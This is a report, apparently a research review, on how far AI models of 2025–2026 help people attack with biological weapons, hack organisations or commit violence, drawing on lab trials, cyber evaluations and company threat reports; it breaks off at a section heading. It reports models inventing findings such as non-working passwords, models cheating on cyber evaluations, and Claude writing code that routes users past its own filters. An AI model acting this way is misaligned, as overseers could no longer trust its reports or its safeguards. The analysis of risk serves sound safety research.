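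A difference of two people means very little, and the experiment had other weaknesses. Staff helped participants who got stuck, which may have hidden some of the effect. The total for the second round is also unclear, because the paper reports three successes out of five in the group without AI, but its counts add up to two. Romero-Severson and colleagues present the experiment as a pilot and recommend that future studies focus on how AI helps, since it will be hard to find enough participants for a firm statistical result. In an early version of their set-up, for example, a ChatGPT model that could see and speak kept telling volunteers to press a red button that the equipment didn't have.

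Hong and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap between test scores and laboratory results. First, experts write the test questions in technical language and include everything relevant, whereas a novice at a bench has to notice that something is wrong, describe it, and judge whether the answer makes sense. Second, participants used the models unevenly. Two in five never showed a model a picture of their work, although an expert would ask for a photograph of sickly cells. Heavy users of AI also did no better at cell culture than light users.

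Zhang and colleagues found the same weakness in written tests. Models alone often scored higher than novices using them, so the novices were not making full use of the models. On a set of molecular biology questions, for example, the best model alone scored 0.492, while novices with AI scored 0.253. This is a reason to expect uplift to grow even if models stop improving, because people can learn to use them better and others can build tools that require less skill.

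Another explanation is that a laboratory procedure produces nothing until its last step works, whereas a written test gives credit for each correct answer. Suppose AI gets 40 people to a difficult final step that only 30 would have reached without it, and one in eight passes that step. Five people then succeed instead of about four, so the final count hardly reflects the ten extra people who got that far. In Active Site's data, the group with AI led at almost every step but not at the end, which is what one would expect if a late step was hard and the models of 2025 did little to help people pass it.

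It's harder to say which kind of study comes closer to a real attack. Active Site's trial made the work easier in some ways. Participants had a working laboratory and all the materials, did the tasks separately rather than as one project, and did not have to hide what they were doing. An attacker would have to obtain the materials, perhaps from DNA suppliers that screen orders. In other ways the trial made the work harder. Participants could not ask anybody for help, were not supposed to study at home, and had only eight weeks. An attacker may have years, and a stronger motive than the participants, who were paid an hourly wage and a completion bonus.

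### Can a model teach what people learn by hand?

The studies bear on an older dispute about tacit knowledge, the practical skill that is hard to learn from text. Peppin and colleagues gave it as a main reason for doubting that chatbots matter much, and Romero-Severson and colleagues likewise hold that an untrained person usually lacks skill more than knowledge. If they are right, a model that could supply everything in the textbooks would still leave its user unable to do the work.

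In the RAND paper *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments create a false sense of security when they assume that attackers need tacit knowledge that models can't provide. They examine the case of a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses and built a bomb, along with past efforts to write down how to produce viruses. From these examples they list what makes a technical project succeed, and argue that a language model can put those things into words. They also report that three models from 2024, one of them open-weight, gave accurate guidance on producing a live virus during long conversations. They conclude that models could already guide a motivated person towards a biological weapon.

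The bomber showed that a determined amateur can learn difficult practical chemistry without a teacher, which is evidence against tacit knowledge as a barrier. But he did it in 2011, long before chatbots could have helped, so written sources were enough for him. We can't infer much from one success about how often such attempts fail, and chemicals are easier to work with than living cells, which die if the temperature is wrong or something contaminates them.

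The conversations show that the models' instructions were accurate, but they can't show whether a novice could follow them, or could keep a conversation on course without knowing which answers to question. Active Site's participants used stronger models than the ones Brent and McKelvey tested and got usable step-by-step instructions for some tasks, but 73 of the 77 still did not complete the core sequence.

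However, the trial only partly supports the sceptics. Cell culture was considered a classic tacit skill, one that students learn from a mentor in person, but more than half of the novices without AI learned it. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Some of what people call tacit knowledge can evidently be shown, even if it can't be written down, and much of it is already publicly available on video.

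One of the tasks where the models most clearly failed to help involved a lot of ordinary, explicit knowledge. Participants had to analyse genetic sequences and choose the right materials, and the models often got these wrong. Participants with AI made their first requests for materials sooner than the others, but they didn't request the correct ones any more often.

Better models should correct mistakes of this kind first, which matters for any forecast. Hong and colleagues already point to newer systems, trained specifically for biology, that make far fewer errors in analysing sequences. The weak result of 2025 therefore has at least two causes, the participants' lack of manual skill and the models' wrong answers, and only the first is likely to last. The published results don't show how much each contributed. The best way to find out would be to repeat the trial with current models and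 similarly skilled participants.

### Novices, experts and the people between them

Most of the argument so far has been about beginners, because they far outnumber trained virologists. If AI could make a beginner dangerous, there would be many more potential attackers. But people with training start much closer to being able to carry out an attack. The FBI concluded that a scientist at an American biodefence laboratory sent the anthrax letters of 2001.

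Suppose, to use invented numbers, that AI raises a novice's chance of success from 0.01% to 0.03% and a trained biologist's from 5% to 8%. The novice's chance triples, but the biologist's rises by 150 times as many percentage points. Novices would therefore have to outnumber biologists among would-be attackers by more than 150 to one before AI's help to novices produced more extra successes than its help to biologists.

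*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review published in September 2026, suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more from AI than novices, because they can ask precise questions and judge the answers. Specialists could also use AI to work in a neighbouring field they don't know. If this is right, trials on novices give a late warning, because models will have been helping better-prepared people for some time before novices start to succeed.

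Anthropic's 2026 trial, also conducted only on paper, asked biologists with doctoral-level training but no background in weapons or defence to write a complete protocol for producing a difficult virus. According to the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's report on its tests of that model, six people had only the internet, ten also had Claude Opus 4.6, and twelve had Mythos Preview without its safeguards. Everyone had 16 hours. Graders then looked for 18 possible critical failures, any one of which would make the whole procedure fail.

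Protocols written with Mythos Preview had 4.3 critical failures on average, compared with 6.6 for Opus 4.6, and were significantly better than those of the internet-only group. Nobody produced a complete protocol. The best had two critical failures, and all but two participants had at least four. Anthropic had decided to treat an average below 1.8 as notable, and the Mythos Preview average was well above that.

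Groups of six to twelve are small, so differences between them may be due to chance. For example, an earlier group using Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 failures, fewer than the group using its successor. This may be chance, or the earlier group may have done better because it could spread its 16 hours over four days instead of three. The number of failures is also hard to translate into danger. A protocol with two fatal errors will fail, just like one with ten, if nobody corrects them, but a team doing the work will run into the errors and can fix two more easily than ten.

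Anthropic also had the model write the protocol by itself five times, which is the third condition that Vaccaro and colleagues ask for. Those protocols averaged 4.0 critical failures, so on this task the biologists, who had doctorates, added nothing measurable to what the model could do alone.

In a second, more open-ended exercise, ten biologists used Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic biological attack. The graders found no plan that was both much improved by the model and likely to succeed, and they noted that the model would develop an unworkable idea at length without flagging the problem. In separate testing, more than a dozen specialists gave the model a median score of 2 out of 4 for uplift, meaning that it saves an expert meaningful time. Several said that it helped most in areas they knew least about, though one cautioned that this may partly reflect how hard it is to spot mistakes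 outside one's own field.

### The models of late 2026

In tests Anthropic published in September 2026, Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on an updated version of the virology test that Zhang and colleagues had used, far above the expert average of 0.221. Claude Mythos Preview, which already has several successors, had scored 0.574 on the older version. Because successive models get nearly the same score, well above the experts, the test is no longer much use for judging which model is more dangerous.

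Anthropic therefore relied mostly on people to judge the risk. Biology specialists again gave a median uplift score of 2 out of 4, and those who had also tried the previous model rated the new one the same or lower. A group of Anthropic's science fellows tried to design a biological agent capable of mass harm, and graders rated their plans as only marginally feasible.

In one defensive exercise, five teams had 16 hours to work out how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Each team paired a biologist with someone skilled in using language models. The biologists were plant disease specialists on two teams and general microbiologists on the other three. The graders could not reliably tell which plans came from the specialists, and the best generalist team outscored one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without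 the model. These results fit the idea that AI lets trained scientists work outside their own field. But every team used AI, so the exercise can't show how much the model helped the generalists, and participants' opinions about what they could have done without it are a weak substitute for a comparison group.

Anthropic could not be certain whether Mythos 5.1 can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a known biological weapon, so it treats the model as though it can. It also judged that the model cannot yet replace the rare experts a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon, because the model produces few original ideas, has poor strategic judgement, and tends to make mistakes that only an expert would catch.

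The outside assessment *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* agrees with the second conclusion but questions how Anthropic reached it. Anthropic relied heavily on the opinions of possibly fewer than ten experts, only three of them on the chemical side, and reported no third-party check of its biological findings. These criticisms are fair. Expert ratings take a lot of time to collect, as the review notes, and a handful of them can disagree sharply. Two of the three chemists compared the model to a knowledgeable specialist, while the third scored it 0.

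A laboratory trial would give better evidence, but it takes even longer. According to METR, Active Site's trial took four people more than a year of dedicated work and cost $1.9 million, and four new leading models came out while it was running. Companies often have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and its planned release. The author proposes running such trials about twice a year, alongside the quicker tests, and having safeguards ready before a trial shows they are needed. If a trial then finds more uplift than expected, the developer of a closed model can tighten its safeguards. The author acknowledges that this doesn't work for releases that can't be reversed.

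### Working scientists who used Claude

Trials measure what people can do with AI when asked to. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report describes five cases in which working biologists used Claude on their own initiative. The report does not name their countries or claim that any of them intended harm.

In the first, Anthropic's filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The application proposed work at a military research institute to make chikungunya, a painful mosquito-borne disease, more transmissible and better at escaping immunity. Such research can lead to better vaccines or to a more dangerous virus. The request came through a platform serving dozens of life scientists in places where Anthropic does not offer its models. The platform's developers later routed sensitive requests to other companies' more permissive models, using code that Claude had largely written.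 Claude also helped edit later write-ups of the chikungunya research.

In the second case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about how bird flu adapts to mammals. The researcher's plans included making altered viruses, and their group probably had physical samples. Because filters blocked this work on stronger models, the researcher used Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which are among the weakest. Anthropic estimates that Claude gave limited, mostly clerical help with data analysis and study planning.

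In the third case, a user had Claude Opus 5 draft a whole grant application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis and experimental design, on how orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, disable the body's defences. The filters allowed this because the stated aim was to weaken the virus, but the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one. The last two cases involved the computer-aided design of toxins, largely for medical purposes. Anthropic's filter mostly did not block this work because it is designed to keep novices away from known weapons with catastrophic potential. In one of these two cases, the researcher had asked Claude to describe the toxins vaguely in official progress reports.

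News coverage made the cases sound more clear-cut than they were. An Associated Press story published by ABC News, *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026), opens with Anthropic blocking "bad actors" and mentions the biological research in the same sentence as cyberattacks. Anthropic banned accounts in these cases, mainly for getting around its regional restrictions, but by then its AI had already helped with most of the work.

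The cases are weak evidence of uplift, because nobody knows what these scientists would have achieved without Claude. People who already run laboratories and write grant applications could presumably have written these ones without it, only more slowly. Writing a grant application in an hour saves time, but a weapons programme is unlikely to fail at that step. Anthropic says that the cases are not evidence of an imminent biological threat. They are more useful as a correction to the trials. The people Anthropic was worried enough to investigate were trained, had institutional support and in some cases had access to viruses, so they had already overcome the barriers that stopped most of Active Site's novices.

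A conversation reveals little about its purpose. When Anthropic examined 30 days of activity associated with institutions of states it considers adversaries, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Even the researchers may not know what their work is for. Biopreparat, the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme, employed thousands of scientists, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive research.

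## How much AI helps people who attack computers

A large trial of AI and hacking found nearly as little benefit as Active Site's trial in biology. Yet during the trial, attackers were already using AI to break into companies and governments. The results differ partly because the trial tested chatbots while attackers were moving to agents, and partly because much of the record of real attacks comes from one AI company that selected and judged the cases itself.

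### A trial with chatbots

RAND ran the trial for the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, in which 157 people attempted practice attacks between September 2025 and January 2026. Only half of them could use AI. That half used leading 2025 models, including OpenAI's GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, as chatbots. The trial had three attack chains, each a series of linked steps that make up a whole attack.

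In most cases, AI made no statistically significant difference to how many people completed a chain. Even with eight hours, nearly everyone failed the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with a technical background.

A gain of 18 points would matter a great deal if it is real, but a trial of this size can easily fail to detect one. As an invented example, suppose 40 novices have AI and 40 do not, and AI truly raises the completion rate from 20% to 38%. Fewer than half of such trials would find a statistically significant difference. The results on the harder chains are easier to interpret. The chatbots of 2025 may have helped beginners, but they did not turn many of them into competent attackers within a day.

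AI helped novices most with the first questions in a chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" because AI seemed to give people some basic skills or the motivation to carry on, rather than simply making them better at every step. This could lead more people to try hacking, even if most get stuck later. Counting only participants who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI and technical participants 1.4 times as fast, but neither difference was statistically significant.

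Models refused requests from half of the participants who had AI, and 40% of those people needed three or more follow-ups, which slowed them down. Unlike Active Site's trial, which removed the models' filters, this one left the guardrails in place, so it may understate how much the same models could help an attacker who had already found a way past them.

### The same challenges with agents

A few months later, RAND gave the challenges to agents. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) used Anthropic's coding agent with two models available in April 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The agents solved every challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers gave them simple instructions that needed no real knowledge of security, and otherwise stepped in only when a process had stalled.

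This is close to the model-only condition that Vaccaro and colleagues ask for. When the user contributes so little, their success rate is roughly the agent's. On the harder chains, the agent would take a novice from almost certain failure to almost certain success. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone able to install the agent can now do what technically trained people with a chatbot could not do in 2025.

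RAND's researchers ran the agents themselves, however, so the follow-up doesn't show how often a real novice would get the agent working and recognise a wrong result. In one run, an agent also used progress that a different model had already made on the same system, which made the run easier than a fresh attempt. Real attackers could benefit in the same way from an incident that a company had only partly cleaned up. Test scores in this field also need some care, because AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations.

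The challenges were also easier than many real targets. Their designers had made sure there was a way in, and nobody was watching for an attack.

### Break-ins at real organisations

The best-known case dates from the same autumn as the trial. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group that the company attributes to the Chinese state used Claude against about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic detected the group in mid-September 2025 and confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

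Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. At its peak, the AI made thousands of requests, often several per second. The operators chose the targets and approved the main decisions, such as when to begin an attack and what data to take. In one example, the AI worked for one to four hours, then a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the next stage.

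If AI really does 80 to 90% of the work, and does it as well as the staff would, the same staff could in principle run five to ten times as many operations. In this campaign, Claude's work was not as good as theirs. It often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check everything. Smith (2025) concluded in *Anthropic says it ‘disrupted’ what it calls ‘the first documented case’* that a fully autonomous cyberattack was still probably "a pipe dream, at least for now".

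Five of the cases in Anthropic's September 2026 threat report suggest that this way of working has since spread well beyond one state.

| Who | Scale | What ran with little human involvement |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected Russian state spies | More than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and Europe | Much of the operation, including changes to malicious software that security products had recognised, though people chose each target |
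| Criminals with suspected links to the extortion group ShinyHunters | Data from about 200 customers of one software provider, and over a terabyte from another company | Nearly all the work in the theft from the software provider |
| A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | About 50 organisations | Research into new software flaws, and the collection of public documents |
| A Russian-speaking actor seeking money | About 30 AI companies in roughly four days | Tests and attacks on websites, within limits the operator set |
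| One French-speaking political hacker | 42 targets, with internal access to at least 14 | Reconnaissance and theft, for long stretches |

The Russian group stole hundreds of gigabytes of data. It copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government authority in North Africa. In one of the criminal cases, the attackers went from a single stolen access token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. The actor who attacked the AI companies tried to reach an unreleased Claude model but failed every time.

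The political hacker is the clearest example of what AI can do for one person. The hacker stole data from political parties, media and related organisations, including about 140,000 records containing people's political opinions. They then combined this data with tens of millions of records from earlier leaks and built a search site where anyone could look up supporters of a political movement by name. Claude did much of the programming. A team could have built such a site without AI, but that would have taken time, money and several people willing to take part in a crime.

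Anthropic cautions that a person directed every step of the operations behind several of the most serious break-ins, so more automation does not necessarily mean more harm. The company says none of the operations depended on an entirely new technique. Most relied on familiar weaknesses such as stolen passwords and unpatched systems, although two of the attackers used AI to find previously unknown flaws.

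It's hard to say how much of this the attackers could have done without AI. Russian intelligence and ShinyHunters were both stealing data on a large scale before they had AI agents, so AI mainly gave them more labour. One of the Chinese students had interned at a security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking, which makes that group a poor example of novices. Anthropic's claim that sophisticated attacks no longer need sophisticated attackers is plausible, and RAND's follow-up supports it, but these cases alone don't establish it.

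### The trend in banned accounts

Anthropic has also tried to measure a trend, which individual cases cannot show. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examined 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and gave each a risk score from 0 to 100. The share of accounts that scored medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second.

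The score adds three judgements: how threatening the user was, how much the model contributed to the harm the user wanted, and how much harm resulted or could have resulted. Because the parts are added and not multiplied, someone who writes working malicious software but has no known victim can still get a substantial score. Adding them is sensible if the score is used to decide which accounts deserve attention. But Guru and colleagues acknowledge that the score doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed, so the rise to 56% doesn't mean that more than half of the users did serious damage.

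The sample may also have changed. Guru and colleagues chose accounts for which they had enough detail to classify the user's methods. Suppose that 150 attackers used Claude in each half of the year, 100 of them low risk and 50 medium risk or higher. If the company documented all of them in the first half, the riskier attackers would make up 33% of the sample. If its investigators then learned to concentrate on serious cases, and in the second half documented all 50 of the riskier attackers but only 40 of the others, that share would rise to 56% even though the attackers had not changed.

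Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may explain part of the rise, but they note that more users were asking for help with networks they had already entered, which suggests a real change in behaviour. The changes they report in specific techniques are fairly small. Searches for user accounts inside a victim's systems rose by about 9% and automated data theft by about 6%, while the development of attack tools fell by 12%. The median account used AI for 16 techniques in both halves of the year.

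Most attackers still used AI mainly to prepare. Of the 832 accounts, 560 asked for malicious software, but only 54 used AI to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network. Those 54 had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. Some of that difference may be because the score counts the model's contribution, and hands-on help during a break-in contributes more than advice beforehand.

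Guru and colleagues found only a weak correlation (0.28) between a user's technical skill and the rest of the risk score, so differences in skill account for about 8% of the variation. The correlation could be weak because AI now lets unskilled people do dangerous things, or because investigators find it hard to judge people's skill from their conversations with a model.

### Why the trial and the field disagree

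Newer models can't be the whole explanation, because the Chinese espionage campaign took place in the same autumn as RAND's trial and so used models of about the same age. Unlike RAND's participants, the spies were professionals and had built a system in which AI agents did the work.

Attackers generally seem to have preferred agents by then. Four in five of the accounts that Guru and colleagues studied had used Anthropic's coding agent, though the sample may overrepresent these accounts if agents leave more detailed records than chat does. RAND's trial was therefore a good test of what chatbots could do for beginners, but not of how attackers were actually using AI.

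An agent can also use far more computing power than a person typing questions. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, an AISI study, tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on a simulated corporate network and a simulated industrial system. The models did better the more computing power they could use, with no sign of the gains levelling off. A model that seems mediocre in a short conversation may therefore get much further if it can work for hours.

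The age of the models matters too. RAND's follow-up used newer models and agents at the same time, so its results can't separate the two effects. AISI's later tests avoid this problem by giving different models the same task under the same conditions, and some newer models succeed where older ones always fail.

Another part of the gap arises because RAND gave everyone the same targets and measured how often they succeeded, whereas a criminal can try thousands of targets and exploit whichever ones they break into. Suppose that a hacker working by hand attacks 20 organisations a month and breaks into 2% of them, while one with AI agents attacks 1,000 and breaks into 1%. The hacker with agents can expect ten break-ins a month, compared with one every two or three months by hand, but someone who measured only success per target would conclude that AI had made the attacker half as effective.

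The field record overstates how much AI helps attackers in a different way, because Anthropic selects notable cases and leaves out the attackers who tried to use Claude and failed. Anthropic can see what happens on its own service but often has to infer what happened to the victims. It also sells AI for defence as well as general use, so it has a commercial interest in people taking AI attacks seriously, though it has an equally obvious interest in not seeming to cause them.

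The evidence suggests that the chatbots of 2025 gave beginners modest help getting started, while agents did a great deal of work for capable attackers. By the spring of 2026, agents could complete on their own the practice attacks that had defeated the participants in RAND's trial, so the trial is a poor guide to what beginners can do now. Anthropic's data cannot show how much the total number of successful attacks has grown.

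### What the strongest models can do alone

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems "cannot reliably execute long, multi-stage attack sequences" without people, according to TechInformed. Agents lost track of what they were doing and failed to recover from simple errors. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network.

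AISI then built harder networks. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that two OpenAI models had broken into the hardest one without human help. The network, called Zero Energy, belongs to a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with a security company, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. Unlike RAND's challenges, it had no planted way in.

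EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11, with a technical fault stopping the twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate could be as low as about 80%, but luck doesn't explain 12 successes in 12 runs.

The models received a goal but no instructions on how to reach it. They formed hypotheses, tested them, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier networks. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that a typical run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while the earlier GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429 for the same work.

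Several features of the test made the models' task easier than a real attack. AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards. The network had automatic protection on its computers, but no security staff and no AI system to respond to an intrusion. One standard Windows protection was off for technical reasons, and the computers lacked updates from September 2026 onwards. A configuration mistake also let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones.

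Other differences could make a real company easier or harder to attack than Zero Energy, the simulated one. Zero Energy was small and had no cloud services, which most organisations now use. It also had no real users to deceive and none of the forgotten old systems that give attackers a way into many companies, so an ordinary company may be easier to break into in those respects. AISI also notes that a larger budget, better supporting software or a human guide could improve these results.

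AISI did not measure how much the models help a human attacker. But few people could break into a hardened network unaided, and the model nearly always can, so the uplift for most people would be close to the model's own success rate. In practice, that uplift depends on whether an attacker can get the model to do it. Customers use these models with safeguards on, and AISI says its results don't reflect performance under those conditions.

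Tests on real products suggest similar ability. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model found and exploited a flaw in a common browser, and found another in an up-to-date mobile device. The browser was running without one of its main protections, so the attack would not have fully compromised it in ordinary use.

OpenAI rates a model's cyber ability "Critical" if the model can independently find and exploit serious unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems, or can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a general goal. Before releasing Astra, the company said it could not rule out that level. Zero Energy closely resembles the second case, except that it was a simulation with no defenders.

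AI models' cyber capabilities have also repeatedly improved faster than forecast. AISI tracks the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete with 80% reliability, where length is the time a human expert would take. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 that it was doubling every 4.7 months. At the earlier rate, task length would grow about 2.8 times in a year, compared with about 5.9 times at the later one. Newer models then exceeded the faster trend. Open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones on AISI's cyber tests in mid-2026.

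### Whether defenders gain as much

An AI system that can find a flaw in a program can help an attacker exploit it or help the program's owner repair it. Defenders have used such systems heavily. In November 2026 the head of the NCSC, Richard Horne, said that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the Linux project had repaired more than a thousand in its core software in one month. Experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attackers exploiting such flaws, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026), but Horne warned that one could come within months.

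Three weeks later the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI, affecting organisations in several sectors. The account in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) includes no figure from the NCSC. The two statements may both be true. If criminals who used to attack by hand switch to agents, attacks that use AI will rise even if the total stays the same. The total may also have started to rise before the NCSC's count showed it. In either case, the judgement of the experts who met in January, that AI's effect on hacking was incremental, needs to be reconsidered.

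The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses in these attacks were new, which agrees with Anthropic's account of its own cases. This matters for the balance between attackers and defenders, because AI seems to be helping them with different problems. Software makers are using it to remove previously unknown flaws, while attackers are mostly using it to exploit stolen passwords, exposed systems and old flaws that victims never repaired. Fixing new flaws in software doesn't stop attackers from using stolen passwords.

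More updates can also create work for defenders. Attackers can learn from each update that older versions of the program have a flaw, and AI shortens the time they need to exploit it. An organisation that installs updates within hours benefits overall, but one that takes months is left with a growing list of published weaknesses. The NCSC similarly says that AI leaves less room for error to organisations that neglect the basics.

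Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that David Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argued in September that AI favours attackers because defenders cannot yet use it as freely. If an attacker's AI agent crashes a hospital's computers, the attacker loses little and can try another target. If the hospital's own defensive agent wrongly shuts down the same computers, patients may come to harm, so the hospital will want a person to approve the agent's actions, which slows the defence.

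Cost may favour attackers as well. *Tipping the Scales* (2025) argues that the most capable AI takes so much computing that defenders may not be able to afford to use it on all their systems, while an attacker can choose a small part to examine closely. If a thorough search of one system cost $200, a company with 5,000 systems would have to pay $1 million to search them all, but an attacker would only have to pay for one.

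This argument is strongest for things particular to one organisation, such as its passwords and network setup, and weaker for software that many organisations share. If a million companies use the same program, its maker can search it for flaws once and protect every customer who installs the update, so the cost per company is tiny. An attacker who finds a flaw first can use it against many victims, but only until the maker fixes it and the victims install the update.

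Attackers' costs are already low. Anthropic argues that AI reduces the cost of an attack without reducing the likely gain, so targets that once weren't worth attacking become profitable. One of the criminals in its report sought at least $1.5 million from a single victim. If an attack cost $168, the typical price of a successful run on Zero Energy, one payment of that size would cover almost 9,000 attempts. Real attackers also risk prison and have to get past safeguards, but computing no longer makes attacks expensive. Some attackers don't even pay for the computing. The French-speaking hacker worked for a month using access keys stolen from paying customers.

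Guru and colleagues expect defenders to gain more than attackers in the long run, because AI will find flaws before new software is released, though they say the transition will be difficult. Safeguards could help if they slow attackers more than defenders, which is why Anthropic gives verified security professionals wider access. The forecast is reasonable for new software from competent makers, but less convincing for equipment already in use in hospitals, factories and small businesses, because some of it will never receive another update.

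None of the tests described here can settle the question, because they measured attack without defence. Sperisen and colleagues want future tests to include defenders who can notice an intrusion and respond, although such tests cost much more and their results depend on how skilled the defenders are. An agent making several requests a second may be easier to notice than a patient human intruder. The NCSC has already told all organisations that progress in the strongest models has changed the risks they face, in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), published on the same day as AISI's results.

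## Violence, fraud, sexual imagery and propaganda

Making a biological weapon or breaking into a hardened network takes rare skills, so the main question is whether AI can supply them. Shootings, scams, fake nudes and propaganda take much less skill, and all of them happened on a large scale before chatbots existed. AI mostly makes them cheaper, quicker or more numerous, so its effect is hard to isolate. A swindler who uses AI to write to 25,000 people, for example, could have written to some of them without it.

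### Attackers who consulted AI

Tech Against Terrorism keeps a tracker of attacks and plots in which people used AI as an operational assistant. By July 2026 it listed more than 30 public cases of terrorism, violent extremism or mass violence, according to Deutscher Präventionstag (2026), a German crime-prevention body. The cases involved at least 11 AI tools and were linked to more than 70 deaths.

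A death can be linked to AI in this way even if the attacker would have killed the same people without it. If AI raised each attack's chance of success from 50% to 55%, about one death in eleven, or six of the 70, would be due to AI. If it raised the chance from 25% to 50%, half would be. The tracker would show 70 deaths in both cases.

The count will also rise as chatbots become an ordinary way to look things up, just as most attackers today have presumably used a search engine. But it misses cases in which nobody examined the attacker's devices or the police did not release the details.

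The best-known early case is a bombing in Las Vegas. On 1 January 2025, an American special forces soldier blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel and died at the scene. Police found that he had used ChatGPT while planning the attack, with questions about explosives, ammunition and the legality of fireworks, according to Fortune (2025). The explosion caused minor injuries to seven people and almost no damage to the hotel, as an earlier article in Fortune (2025) reported. (A later police report, published by The Black Vault, counts six injured.)

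Law enforcement described this as the first known case of someone using ChatGPT to build an explosive device, according to Breaking Defense's *Overlooking the obvious*. But a search engine could have answered the questions that police made public, and the attacker had years of military training. ChatGPT may have saved him some time, but no published evidence shows that he needed it.

Much less is known about what ChatGPT contributed to the February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in which an 18-year-old killed eight people and then herself. Months earlier, OpenAI's automatic review had flagged her posts about gun violence scenarios, according to Canadian Press' *OpenAI contacted RCMP about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account after attack* (2026). The company banned the account but did not contact the police until after the attack. Police were still examining her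 devices and online activity later that month, according to MCAC's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026).

The family of a critically wounded 12-year-old alleges in a lawsuit that ChatGPT helped the attacker plan and carry out the killings, as Canadian Press' *Mother of wounded Maya Gebala sues OpenAI over mass shooting* (2026) reports. Michigan Public's *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* (2026) describes a later claim that OpenAI was negligent because it did not report the attacker. The second claim could succeed even if the first failed. If the attacker only described violence to the chatbot, it gave her no practical help, but OpenAI could still have passed on her conversations as a warning.

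In a third case, Indian investigators reportedly allege that the man accused of a bombing in Delhi in November 2025 learned how to make an explosive device from YouTube and ChatGPT. CSIS takes this from a charge sheet, so it is the prosecution's account. Even if it is accurate, YouTube alone might have been enough.

AI may have made a difference even when an attacker could have found the same information elsewhere. Someone who would have given up after a week of searching may persist if a chatbot answers in a minute, suggests what to try next and corrects mistakes.

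Breaking Defense argues that better information could make ordinary attacks much deadlier. It compares the San Bernardino shooting of 2015, which killed 14 people, with the Islamic State's attacks in Paris the same year, which killed 130, and the Boston Marathon bombing with the far deadlier one in Oklahoma City. It attributes much of the difference to knowledge, planning and logistics, all of which AI can help with. The comparison shows that competence matters, but the Oklahoma City bombers had military training and the Paris attackers had an organisation behind them, so information was only one of their advantages.

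A chatbot can also offer company, which a search engine or a manual cannot. CSIS suggests that AI's most significant social effect on terrorism may be on radicalisation, which has usually depended on friends, relatives or recruiters. A chatbot can do part of a recruiter's job by confirming someone's grievances, settling their doubts and keeping them engaged for months. CSIS adds that most isolated people never become terrorists and that extremist material rarely leads to violence by itself. Counting attackers who asked a chatbot for practical help would not measure its effect on radicalisation.

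### Boko Haram's AI units

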